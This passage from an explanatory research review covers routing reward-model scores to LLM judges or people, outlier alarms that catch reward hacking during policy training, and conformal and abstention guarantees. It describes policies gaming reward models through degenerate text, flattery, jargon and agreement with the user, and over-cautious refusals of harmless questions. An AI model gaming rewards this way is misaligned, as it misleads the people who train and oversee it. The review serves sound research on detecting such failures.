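On RewardBench, the judge clearly helps more on pairs with high uncertainty. Sending it the 58 most uncertain pairs raised accuracy by 0.7 points, as much as sending the 1,715 least uncertain pairs would add.

The uncertainty ranking is less informative on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points per thousand judge calls for the most uncertain pairs and by 2.5 points per thousand at the loosest threshold. Uncertainty separated a better half of the benchmark from a worse half but did little to rank pairs within the worse half. Sending the remaining 56% of pairs to the judge would have added another 6.2 points, so the reward model was still making many errors that the judge would have corrected.

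Style caused many of these errors. On the hardest third of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more appealing style, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, below chance. Sending 44.1% of the whole benchmark to the judge raised accuracy on that third to 65.3%, but the judge alone reached 78.9%.

Xu and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as uncertainty rises, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. With this many pairs, a rank correlation of only about −0.2 between uncertainty and correctness would produce p-values this small. The relationship is real, but uncertainty only weakly predicts whether the reward model is right about a single pair.

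The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, which suggests that they are harder for it too. At a threshold of 1.35, evaluating RewardBench took 540 seconds with routing by uncertainty and 361 seconds with random routing. Routing by uncertainty was still more efficient, reaching 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

Combining the reward model and the judge can also be more accurate than using either alone. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the reward model was right 95.8% of the time and the judge 95.5%, but together they were right 98.3% of the time. On the safety questions, however, random routing was more accurate than routing by uncertainty at the loosest threshold (91.6% vs. 90.0%).

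### From benchmarks to policy training

Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a policy. For each of 19,456 prompts, the policy wrote four responses, which makes six pairs. A response's advantage was its average reward difference from the other three. The judge's verdicts counted as differences of 2, 0 or −2.

The table shows the results with the lowest threshold, 1.20. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answers to those of a version of GPT-4, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a rating out of 10.

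| Policy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Trained without the judge | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| 18.3% of pairs sent, by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| 17.5% of pairs sent, at random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Routing by uncertainty does best on all three, but not by much. The confidence interval for the 29.8% runs from 27.6% to 31.7%, which includes the scores of both other trained policies. No run sent every pair to the judge, so we don't know how large the gain could have been. Training was also short, at 76 batches of 256 prompts, so these results are weak evidence about a heavily optimised policy.

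Xu and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and no threshold corresponds to a known error rate among the accepted pairs. Statistical methods for setting a threshold need labelled calibration data. The acceptance rate at a given threshold also varies with the data. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of the pairs from RewardBench and 44.1% of those from RM-Bench to the judge, but only 9.0% of the pairs that came up during policy training. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of requests within what the judge can handle, but this would not control errors.

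### Outliers as an alarm during training

A developer can also use distance to monitor a whole training run. Miao and colleagues built a reward model that compresses its representation of each response into 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from these alone. They trained it to predict people's preferences, with a penalty on how much information the numbers carry about the text. They hoped this would remove irrelevant details, such as length.

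They then measured how far the policy's responses had moved:

1. Compute the compressed representations of responses from the initial policy, and estimate their mean and covariance.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each response from the current policy.
3. Call a response an outlier if its distance would be exceeded by less than 1% of the initial policy's responses, assuming these follow a normal distribution.
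4. Track the share of outliers as training proceeds.

With 128 dimensions, the squared distance averages 128 for the initial policy's responses, and the cutoff is about 168. If the normality assumption holds, the share of outliers starts near 1%. It may start higher because Miao and colleagues first discard the initial policy's most extreme responses to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution. This shrinks the estimated covariance and increases the measured distance of other responses.

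GPT-4 flagged a response as reward hacking if it repeated itself heavily, strayed far from the question, or refused to answer a harmless question out of excessive caution. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the flagged responses were mostly far from the initial policy's responses, while the others were close. The evidence is mainly plots, which do not show what share of hacked responses a given cutoff would catch.

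GPT-4's three criteria cover obvious failures. Flattery, or a confident false claim in fluent prose, would meet none of them. The experiments therefore show that distance detects visibly degenerated text, but not whether it detects subtler exploitation of the reward model.

During training, the share of outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply around the time reward hacking began. Stopping a run when the share rose produced a better policy, according to GPT-4, than training to the end. Stopping early also beat the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy's word probabilities. This test used one language model and two datasets.

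The compressed representation seems essential. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Euclidean distance also failed, even in the compressed representation, because hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily. But a developer can keep an existing reward model for training and add one with a compressed representation as a monitor, as Miao and colleagues did in some runs.

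The distance here is measured from the initial policy's outputs, whereas a deferral rule would normally measure it from the reward model's training data. The two differed in these experiments because the initial policies were trained on ChatGPT conversations and the reward models on Anthropic's preference pairs. The alarm would miss a response that resembles the initial policy's outputs but is unlike anything in the preference data. It could also go off needlessly if a policy had improved in a way its initial version never showed.

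Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance from each response's reward, which penalises unfamiliar responses without deferring them. GPT-4 compared Llama 2 policies trained with and without this penalty. On harmlessness prompts, it preferred the policy trained with the penalty 39% of the time and the other 16%, with ties on the rest. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28% and 24%. The justification for the penalty is the linear argument above, which, when used this way, also assumes that the preference pairs came from the initial policy.

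### Detectors trained on synthetic outliers

Bai and colleagues' detector improved greatly when given ten examples of harmful requests, but a developer may have no examples of the unfamiliar outputs that will appear later. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a language model to generate such examples. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the synthetic texts from familiar ones, so it learned a boundary directly instead of measuring a distance.

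This worked very well when the unfamiliar texts were obviously different. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, a detector for a classifier of harmful responses accepted no school mathematics problems. But 56% to 66% of unfamiliar kinds of harmful response got through. With real examples of those kinds in training, the figures were 22% and 51%.

Abbas and colleagues added a single layer to a frozen 7-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model was right on 98% of RewardBench's chat pairs but only 58% of its reasoning pairs. The added layer distinguished chat from mathematics and code with 94.8% accuracy when trained on synthetic outliers and 95.2% when trained on real reasoning examples.

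The layer can detect a subject on which the reward model often fails, but it cannot identify which scores are wrong. Suppose a developer has 100 chat pairs and 100 reasoning pairs, and a perfect detector defers all the reasoning pairs. This removes 42 of the reward model's 44 errors, and accuracy on the accepted pairs is 98%. But the human or judge also has to decide 58 pairs that the reward model got right.

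## What can be guaranteed about the outputs a deferral rule accepts?

A developer who defers unfamiliar outputs usually wants to know how often the reward model is wrong about the outputs that are accepted. The distance rules described so far don't provide this error rate, because their designers picked the thresholds by hand or from a formula. Several guarantees exist, but the easiest one to get covers false alarms rather than errors.

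### Limiting false alarms

The developer holds out *n* outputs from the same source as the training data, measures their distances $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and compares a new output's distance *d* with them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : d_i \ge d\}}{n+1}$$

This is a conformal p-value with distance as the nonconformity score. If the new output is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the probability that *p* ≤ δ is at most δ, by the same ranking argument as for coverage. With 999 held-out outputs and δ = 0.05, the developer defers an output if at most 49 held-out outputs are as far away or farther, and so defers at most 5% of familiar outputs.

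The held-out outputs don't need ratings. But they can't include outputs that the developer used to estimate the mean and covariance or put in the pool of neighbours, because those would have smaller distances than new outputs.

The guarantee gives no information about unfamiliar outputs. A rule that ignored distance and deferred 5% of all outputs at random would also satisfy it, yet accept 95% of unfamiliar outputs, good or bad.

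Miao and colleagues took their 1% cutoff for outliers from the chi-squared distribution. Squared Mahalanobis distances follow that distribution if the features are normally distributed, which real features may not be. Suppose half of the familiar responses have 30% more variance than average in each of 128 features, and the other half have 30% less. The overall covariance is unchanged, but the nominal 1% cutoff flags more than a fifth of familiar responses. A conformal p-value avoids this problem because it depends only on ranks.

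A developer who screens 10,000 familiar outputs with a 1% false-alarm rate will defer about 100 of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses, works with conformal p-values. For *m* outputs, the developer finds the largest *k* such that the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, and flags the *k* outputs with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flagged outputs are then familiar. To flag 20 outputs out of 1,000 at α = 0.1, all 20 need p-values of at most 0.002, which requires at least 499 held-out outputs. The p-values depend on each other because they share a calibration set, but the guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence.

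This saves human effort on needless checks, but it still doesn't limit errors among the accepted outputs.

### Screening out inputs that break exchangeability

*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar p-values to protect conformal prediction from inputs unlike the calibration set. It applies them to question answering, where a prediction set contains possible answers, and replaces distance with predictive entropy, which is high when a language model spreads its probability over many answers. The system declines to answer if a question's p-value is too low and otherwise returns an ordinary conformal set.

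They tested this on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options each. When calibrated on psychology questions with a target miss rate of 28%, the prediction sets of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model missed the right answer to 83% of mathematics questions. After screening, the sets missed it for 15% of the remaining mathematics questions.

That is a striking improvement, but no theorem guarantees it. The proof shows only that the system has at most a δ probability of declining a question exchangeable with the calibration set. Wang and colleagues set δ equal to the target miss rate, so in this experiment the system could decline up to 28% of such questions. They also concede that two questions can have the same entropy when the model's answers are nearly all right for one and nearly all wrong for the other, so a question passes the test if the model is confidently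 wrong about it.

A second version of the test counts a calibration question only if its prediction set contained the right answer. Wang and colleagues state the same bound for this version, but the bound can't hold in general. Leaving questions out of the count can only lower the p-value, so the second version declines more questions than the first, which already declines a share of about δ. If the 28% of calibration questions left out are those with the highest entropy, the system would decline about 56% of familiar questions.

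### Coverage among accepted outputs

*SConU* screens the test questions but keeps the whole calibration set, so even without distribution shift, the questions that pass are no longer exchangeable with the calibration questions. Any deferral rule raises this problem, because 90% coverage over all outputs doesn't imply 90% coverage over the accepted ones.

Suppose prediction intervals cover 90% of all outputs, and a rule defers 20% of outputs, all of them covered. The accepted outputs then make up 80% of the total, and the covered ones among them make up 70%, so coverage among accepted outputs is 70/80 = 87.5%. Coverage can be much lower if the rule accepts only a few outputs, as it can in any small group.

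A good distance rule should have the opposite effect, since it defers outputs with large errors. If it deferred every miss, coverage among the accepted outputs would be 100%. But 90% overall coverage is compatible with either effect.

As with best-of-n winners, the remedy is to calibrate only on selected outputs. The developer fixes the distance measure and its threshold without looking at the calibration labels, discards every calibration example that the rule defers, and computes *q* from the rest. The rule may depend on the calibration distances, as a p-value does, provided the developer ranks the calibration outputs and the new output together. Trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the narrowest intervals would break the guarantee.

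In the earlier example with 19 calibration errors, the threshold without deferral was 0.75. Suppose the rule defers five of the 19 outputs. The formula then sets the threshold at the largest of the remaining 14 errors, which is 0.50 if the deferred outputs had the five largest errors and 1.40 if they had the five smallest. Deferral therefore narrows the intervals for accepted outputs if distance identifies the outputs with large errors. If it doesn't, the intervals get wider, but the guarantee still holds.

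### Setting a threshold for agreement with people

For preference pairs, a prediction set with both responses counts as covered, so coverage among accepted pairs is still not accuracy. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, guarantee accuracy directly. Their system accepts a judge's verdict on a pair only if the judge's confidence is at least λ. The developer chooses λ from a calibration set of pairs that people have labelled:

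1. Start with a strict threshold. Count the accepted calibration pairs, *n*, and the pairs among them on which the judge disagrees with the human majority, *e*.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true rate of disagreement. This is the largest rate *R* for which *e* or fewer disagreements in *n* pairs would still have a probability of at least δ.
3. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Keep the last threshold before the bound exceeds α.

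With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the judge disagrees with people on at most a share α of the pairs accepted at the selected threshold. Testing many thresholds normally requires correcting for the number of tests. Testing them in a fixed order makes this unnecessary, because the procedure can end at an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes the test by luck, which happens with probability at most δ.

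Agreement on the accepted calibration pairs has to be substantially higher than the agreement the developer guarantees. For α = δ = 0.1, 22 accepted pairs pass only if there are no disagreements, because 0.9²² is slightly less than 0.1. If the first threshold accepts fewer than 22 pairs, it can't pass even with no disagreements, so the developer has to start with a looser one. With 200 accepted pairs, up to 14 disagreements are allowed, so the judge has to agree with people on at least 93% of the pairs before the developer can guarantee 90%.

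The theorem holds for any measure of confidence. A developer could replace the judge with a reward model and accept pairs whose distance from the training data is below a threshold, starting with the closest. If distance predicted errors poorly, the guarantee would still hold, but few pairs, possibly none, would be accepted.

Jung and colleagues found that a judge's own probability is a poor measure because it is overconfident. They instead prompted the judge five times, each time with five example verdicts from a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on summaries, this reduced the expected calibration error from 19.6% to 3.9%.

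They also save money by trying cheaper judges first. A pair goes to Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral's confidence is below its threshold, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. Each judge's threshold is calibrated on the pairs that the previous judges left undecided, with a third of δ allotted to each judge. If all three confidences are too low, the system defers.

In most of the experiments, Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration pairs and δ = 0.1, and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits.

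| Test pairs | Target agreement | Acceptance rate | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |
| ChatArena, answers from new models | 85% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| ChatArena, answers from new models | 90% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

Without the margin in step 2, choosing the loosest threshold at which GPT-4 reached 90% agreement on the calibration set met the target in only 47.5% of runs on the summaries.

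In the last two rows, the calibration and test answers came from different language models. The high success rates are encouraging, but the shift is mild because nobody had trained the new models to produce answers that these particular judges favor. In the last row, 90.7% of runs reached the 90% target, yet average agreement was only 90.1%. Chance alone should move each run's result by most of a point, so for the average to be that low, the runs that failed must have fallen well short. The guarantee allows this because it holds with 90% probability and doesn't limit how bad the other 10% of runs can be.

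People also agreed less on the deferred pairs. When three to five people judged each ChatArena pair, an average of 81.5% sided with the majority on deferred pairs, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones. Sending a deferred pair to one more person may therefore do less to resolve it than the developer hopes.

### Certifying a batch of outputs

Sometimes a developer has a batch of outputs and wants a list of those that are good enough to use. Gui, Jin and Ren, in *Conformal Alignment* (2024), limit the share of unfit outputs on that list, where "unfit" means that a quality score falls at or below a chosen cutoff. The procedure again uses conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg step:

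1. Use part of the labelled data to train a predictor *g* of whether an output is fit. Its inputs could include the reward model's score and the distance from the training data.
2. For each new output *j*, compute

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{calibration output } i \text{ is unfit and } g_i \ge g_j\}}{n+1}.$$

3. Apply Benjamini–Hochberg at level α, and certify the outputs it selects.

A small p-value means that the predictor rated few unfit calibration outputs as highly as the output being tested. On average, at most a fraction α of the certified outputs are unfit.

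Suppose 100 of 499 calibration outputs are unfit, the batch contains 200 new outputs, and α is 0.1. To certify 100 of the new outputs, the developer needs each of them to have a p-value of at most 0.1 × 100/200 = 0.05. At most 24 of the 100 unfit calibration outputs can then score as high as the lowest-scoring certified output. The batch should contain about 40 unfit outputs, and if 24% of them pass, about 10 of the 100 certified outputs would be unfit, which is the tenth that α permits.

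The number of outputs that pass depends on the language model that wrote them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Gui and colleagues counted an answer as fit if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. At α = 0.05, the procedure certified about half of the fit answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none of those from OPT-13B, an older model that got about half of the questions wrong. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for the procedure to work. Accepting answers that were 95% likely to be correct by the model's own estimate let through too many errors.

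Gui and colleagues also certified machine-written reports on chest X-rays, though fewer passed than trivia answers did. A report counted as fit if software found that it matched a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. They point out that such software can disagree with human evaluation, in which case the guarantee applies to the software's result.

The limit is an average over batches and calibration sets, so a single list can far exceed it. For example, a procedure that certified nothing nine times out of ten, and produced a list that was half unfit the tenth time, would average 5%.

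Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, argue that methods of this type can miss many good outputs because they substitute the cutoff for the not-yet-observed quality score. Their alternative estimates how likely each output is to be unfit and selects the outputs least likely to be. It can certify more outputs, but it controls the share of unfit ones only when the sample is large and the model of the quality scores is correct. They also extend it to covariate shift.

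*Trust or Escalate* and *Conformal Alignment* both need exchangeable data, and the proof in *Trust or Escalate* also requires independent draws. Optimisation can easily break exchangeability. Suppose that in the example above, training leads the policy to write unfit responses that the predictor scores highly, so that 60% of them pass instead of 24%. About 24 of 114 certified outputs would then be unfit, or 21% instead of 10%. The Benjamini–Hochberg step would make this worse by loosening its cutoff, because more outputs would have small p-values.

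### A bound for smooth rewards

A guarantee for each individual output, wherever it came from, requires an assumption about the reward itself. The natural one is smoothness. Suppose that moving a distance *t* in the representation changes the true reward *r* by at most *Lt* and the reward model's score $\hat r$ by at most $\hat L t$. Let *z* be a new output and *z*′ a labelled neighbour at distance *t*, on which the reward model's error is *e*. Going from the score of *z* to its true reward by way of the neighbour gives

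$$|\hat r(z) - r(z)| \le |\hat r(z) - \hat r(z')| + |\hat r(z') - r(z')| + |r(z') - r(z)| \le e + (\hat L + L)\,t.$$

If *e* is 0.2 and the two constants add up to 2 points per unit of distance, the error is at most 0.5 for every output within 0.15 of that neighbour. A developer who can tolerate an error of 0.5 could accept those outputs and defer the rest. The bound holds without exchangeability and regardless of how hard the policy was optimised.

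The bound is of little use when changing one word can greatly change a response's rating. Suppose a labelled response correctly states that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol and has a rating of 5. Adding "not" before "safe" makes the response false, and raters would give it a 1. If the extra word moves the representation by only 0.05, the bound holds only if *L* is at least 4/0.05 = 80. It then guarantees an error of at most 0.5 only within 0.004 of the neighbour, so the developer could accept little more than copies of labelled responses.

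A better representation would put the two sentences far apart. To be useful in general, it would have to separate sentences whenever an edit changes the reward, and keep harmless rewordings close together. Such a representation would already contain most of what the reward model is supposed to learn.

A developer also cannot measure *L*. The steepest change in rating between two labelled responses gives only a lower limit, since the labelled data may not include two responses that differ only by a "not". If two raters give the same response a 3 and a 4, no finite *L* fits both ratings, so the assumption has to be about the average rating over all raters, which nobody observes.

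### Abstaining when the inputs can be anything

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, replace smoothness with a different assumption. Labels are yes or no, and they follow some function in a known, simple class, without exceptions. The test inputs can then be anything, even the choice of an adversary who has studied the trained classifier. The developer needs a whole batch of them, without labels, and does the following:

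1. Train a classifier *h* from the class that fits every training label.
2. Search the class for a function that agrees with *h* on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject the inputs on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

This limits errors because the true labelling function agrees with *h* on all the training examples, which makes it one of the candidates in step 2. So when the search stops, the test inputs that the algorithm accepts and *h* mislabels make up at most a share ε of all test inputs. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rejects few new inputs from the training distribution.

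With *n* labelled and *n* unlabelled examples, both the errors and the rejections of familiar inputs are at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of examples that its functions can label in every possible way. For *d* = 10, *n* = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 5.9%.

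However, the 5.9% is a share of all test inputs, not of the accepted ones. If the algorithm accepts only 12% of inputs, about half of its accepted verdicts could be wrong.

The batch is necessary because an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it endlessly. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this by taking one misclassified image of each of eight handwritten letters and making 3,000 nearly identical copies of each. SelectiveNet, a method that decides what to reject without seeing the test batch, got all the copies wrong. A simplified version of their approach trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejected those that were clearly from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. Policy training is similar because a policy that has found a flaw in a reward model also tends to repeat it.

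Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead charge a fixed cost *c* for each abstention and 1 for each error. Their method considers every function in the class that fits the training labels and chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst loss any of these functions could cause. All of this is computable from the data in hand. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions of training and test inputs, the expected loss per test input is at most

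$$c \cdot d_{TV}(P, Q) + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

For the same *d* and *n*, the second term is only 0.4%. A similar bound holds when an adversary replaces some of the test inputs, with the share of replaced inputs in place of the total variation distance.

These results do not contradict the earlier impossibility theorems for unknown shifts, which allow any relation between inputs and labels and do not let the procedure abstain. But preferences fit the assumptions badly:

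- *The class is not simple.* Suppose the reward is a linear function of a representation with 4,096 numbers, which is a crude reward model by current standards. The VC dimension for preference pairs is then 4,096. To bring the limit of Goldwasser and colleagues down to 5%, a developer would need about 90 million labelled pairs. The second term in the bound of Kalai and Kanade needs about 4 million, which is within reach.
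- *The labels are noisy.* Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if even the best function in the class is wrong on a share η of examples, nobody can guarantee that errors on new inputs and rejections of familiar ones are both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, that is 5%. In preference data, raters contradict each other far more often than 2% of the time.
- *The labelling function can change.* New raters or new guidelines can reverse the preferred response in a pair whose text is the same.

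Goldwasser and colleagues show that their guarantee can in principle be extended to labels that flip with probability at most η < 1/2, given extra labelled examples. If raters split 60/40 on some pairs, this takes on the order of 10¹⁵ extra examples for *d* = 10, *n* = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kalai and Kanade have a more practical version for linear regression, which allows noisy ratings as long as their average is exactly a linear function of the representation. That assumption is as doubtful here as it was in the linear argument for Mahalanobis distance.

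The unlabelled batch is easy to provide because a policy in training already generates thousands of responses. However, the developer has to rerun the algorithm whenever the policy changes.

Even if all the assumptions held, the rule might defer every output. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the rejection rate only for familiar inputs. For the policy's outputs, the bound rises by the total variation distance between the two distributions, so it becomes meaningless as that distance approaches 1. The bound is more useful after a mild shift, because outputs at most five times as likely under the new policy as under the old one add at most five times the rejection rate for familiar inputs.

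The bound of Kalai and Kanade has the same weakness. In the earlier example, where a policy opened nearly every response with the same line, the distance was 0.93. At that distance, if each deferral counts as a loss of 0.2, the guaranteed loss is no better than about 0.19 per output, compared with 0.20 for sending every output to a human.

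## When does distance from the training data fail to signal an error?

A deferral rule based on distance can make two kinds of mistakes. It may accept a wrong score because the output looks like the training data, which leaves an error in the results. It may also defer a correct score because the output doesn't look like the training data, which wastes the time of the human or judge who receives the output.

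How many errors distance-based deferral misses, and how many correct judgments it defers, depends on the mix of outputs. Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 pairs and is right on 80% of the 900 familiar ones and 60% of the 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar pairs would defer 40 of the 220 errors and miss the other 180. It would also defer 60 pairs that the reward model had judged correctly. Accuracy on the accepted pairs would be 80%, compared with 78% without deferral.

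### Errors that look familiar

When a reward model learns a bias from its training data, outputs that exploit the bias resemble that data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 preference pairs from a collection used to train many leading open reward models. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

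Even a slight preference for jargon can decide many comparisons. Suppose two responses are equally good, and one contains jargon that adds nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bonus that best fits a 54.4% win rate for jargon is ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. The reward model adds this small bonus every time, so a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring response will keep the one with jargon in all such comparisons, rather than in 54.4% of them.

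To measure these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses so that they were longer, more list-like, vaguer, heavier on jargon or more flattering to the user. They used 100 questions for each bias and compared each model's choice between the two versions with the majority vote of three people. Across four reward models and three LLM judges, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. For lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too.

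Better reward models still make errors of this kind on ordinary answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, on questions with known answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that a reward model had otherwise gotten right, the models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time.

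Attempts to remove a bias can also overcorrect. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent this, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Neither study measured how far these responses were from the training data. But lists, hedges and agreement with the user are presumably common in any large preference dataset, so a distance rule would accept most of these errors. The rule could detect a bias once the policy had pushed it beyond the range of the data, for example by writing 5,000 words in reply to a simple question. Miao and colleagues likewise showed that their outlier alarm works on visibly degenerate text.

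Labels are more useful than distances for finding and correcting familiar errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs with the biased version labelled as worse, which reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Fein and colleagues removed a direction from the reward model's representation, such as the one separating hedged answers from direct ones. This reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer order, but it did not work for agreement with the user, because the reward model represents helpful and harmful agreement similarly.

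### What the representation leaves out

A distance rule can also accept an error because the representation lacks the feature that matters, as in the earlier example of false claims. Training preserves features that help predict the labels. A feature that never varied in the training data couldn't help, so the network may have discarded it. If it did, other rules computed from that representation can't detect that feature either, including the uncertainty that Xu and colleagues use to send pairs to a judge.

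*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) identifies this as one of two basic failures of feature-based detectors. The other is that the best distance measure depends on the unfamiliar data, which the developer hasn't seen. Usually only a few dimensions of the representation help identify unfamiliar inputs, and the developer can't tell which ones from familiar examples alone. A developer who tuned the distance to catch one kind of reward hacking could therefore miss another.

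### Closer responses, more disagreement

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case where responses moved closer to the reward models' training data while the reward models disagreed more. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO on UltraFeedback, varying β, which controls how strongly DPO holds the policy to its starting point.

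Each version was then trained further on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward was the average score from three small reward models, each trained on a different random resample of UltraFeedback.

| β | Cosine distance from the training data | Standard deviation across the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | in between | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

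The rank correlation with β is −1 for distance and +1 for disagreement, but both rest on only three settings of β. Three values in random order are perfectly increasing one time in six, so neither correlation is statistically significant. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more settings, models and tasks to generalise.

The distance measure is also crude, because it compares each response with the mean of a sample of training examples, which can mislead if the examples form separate clusters. In addition, the distances are for the policies before the second stage of training, while the disagreement appears to be an average over that stage.

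Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that a high β increases reward hacking by pushing responses out of the reward models' training distribution, but their own distance measurements suggest that it moves responses closer to that distribution. Their measure of hacking is also hard to trust. It tracks how far the reward has risen relative to true accuracy, and in one run this gap reached about minus three million. The experiment is a reason not to treat distance and disagreement as interchangeable, but we can't use it to estimate how often they diverge.

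### When disagreement tracks quality

Disagreement between reward models is not a reliable substitute for distance either. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. They labelled the pairs with a larger reward model, which they also used as the standard of quality.

On ordinary responses from the initial policy, disagreement among the reward models had a correlation of −0.05 with quality, so it was almost useless for finding bad responses. Bukharin and colleagues then ran an automated search for responses on which the reward models disagreed strongly, and on those the correlation was −0.70.

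They conclude that disagreement is informative when it is high but of little use for ordinary responses, and that penalising it throughout policy training could add noise. This suggests a strict limit on how many outputs are deferred. Deferring only the outputs with the most extreme disagreement might catch gross failures, but a looser rule would soon be choosing among ordinary outputs nearly at random.

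Even the −0.70 may overstate how informative disagreement is. The search favoured responses that one reward model scored high and the other scored low. The first model's scores were similar in both sets of responses, so disagreement on the searched responses largely reflects how low the second model's score was, and a low score is by itself some evidence of poor quality.

Two reward models trained on the same pairs can also learn the same bias. If both reward jargon, they will agree on the wrong response.

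### The case for penalising unfamiliar responses

Despite these problems, familiarity can help a developer choose among responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use it to make best-of-n sampling more cautious:

1. Sample typical responses from the policy and record the reward model's internal representation of each.
2. Train a second network to predict these representations from the text.
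3. For a new response *y*, use the network's squared prediction error *u*(*y*) as a measure of unfamiliarity. The network has practised only on typical responses, so it should do worse on strange ones.
4. Put the rewards and the errors on a common scale, and keep the response with the highest value of

$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,u(y),$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a small Llama policy and up to 512 responses per question. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar questions. The table shows the share of selected answers that were correct.

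| Benchmark | Reward alone, best *n* | Reward alone, *n* = 512 | Reward with penalty, *n* = 512 | Familiarity alone, *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty more than offset the damage from oversampling on GSM8K and offset part of it elsewhere. The choice of representation mattered a lot. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's representation with that of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at *n* = 512 never exceeded 75%. A more accurate prediction network did slightly worse, apparently because it also predicted the representations of unfamiliar responses well.

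On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward worked best. This result reflects the reward model as much as the penalty. The reward model was an old OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, and Fein and colleagues found that a model of this type did no better than chance at telling correct GSM8K answers from incorrect ones of similar length.

Formatting may also explain much of the gain. The prompt asked for the final answer in a fixed format. In the examples Yu and colleagues show, the high-scoring wrong responses ignored this format, while the responses the penalty favoured followed it. Typical responses follow the format, so preferring typical responses removes those that don't. Open-ended questions rarely have a required format that can be used to filter responses this way.

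Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified model, where each response is a list of normally distributed features. The true reward is a linear function of a few familiar features, which the reward model weights correctly. All of its errors come from the unfamiliar features. If ρ is the standard deviation of those errors divided by that of the true reward, ordinary best-of-n achieves on average a share

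$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

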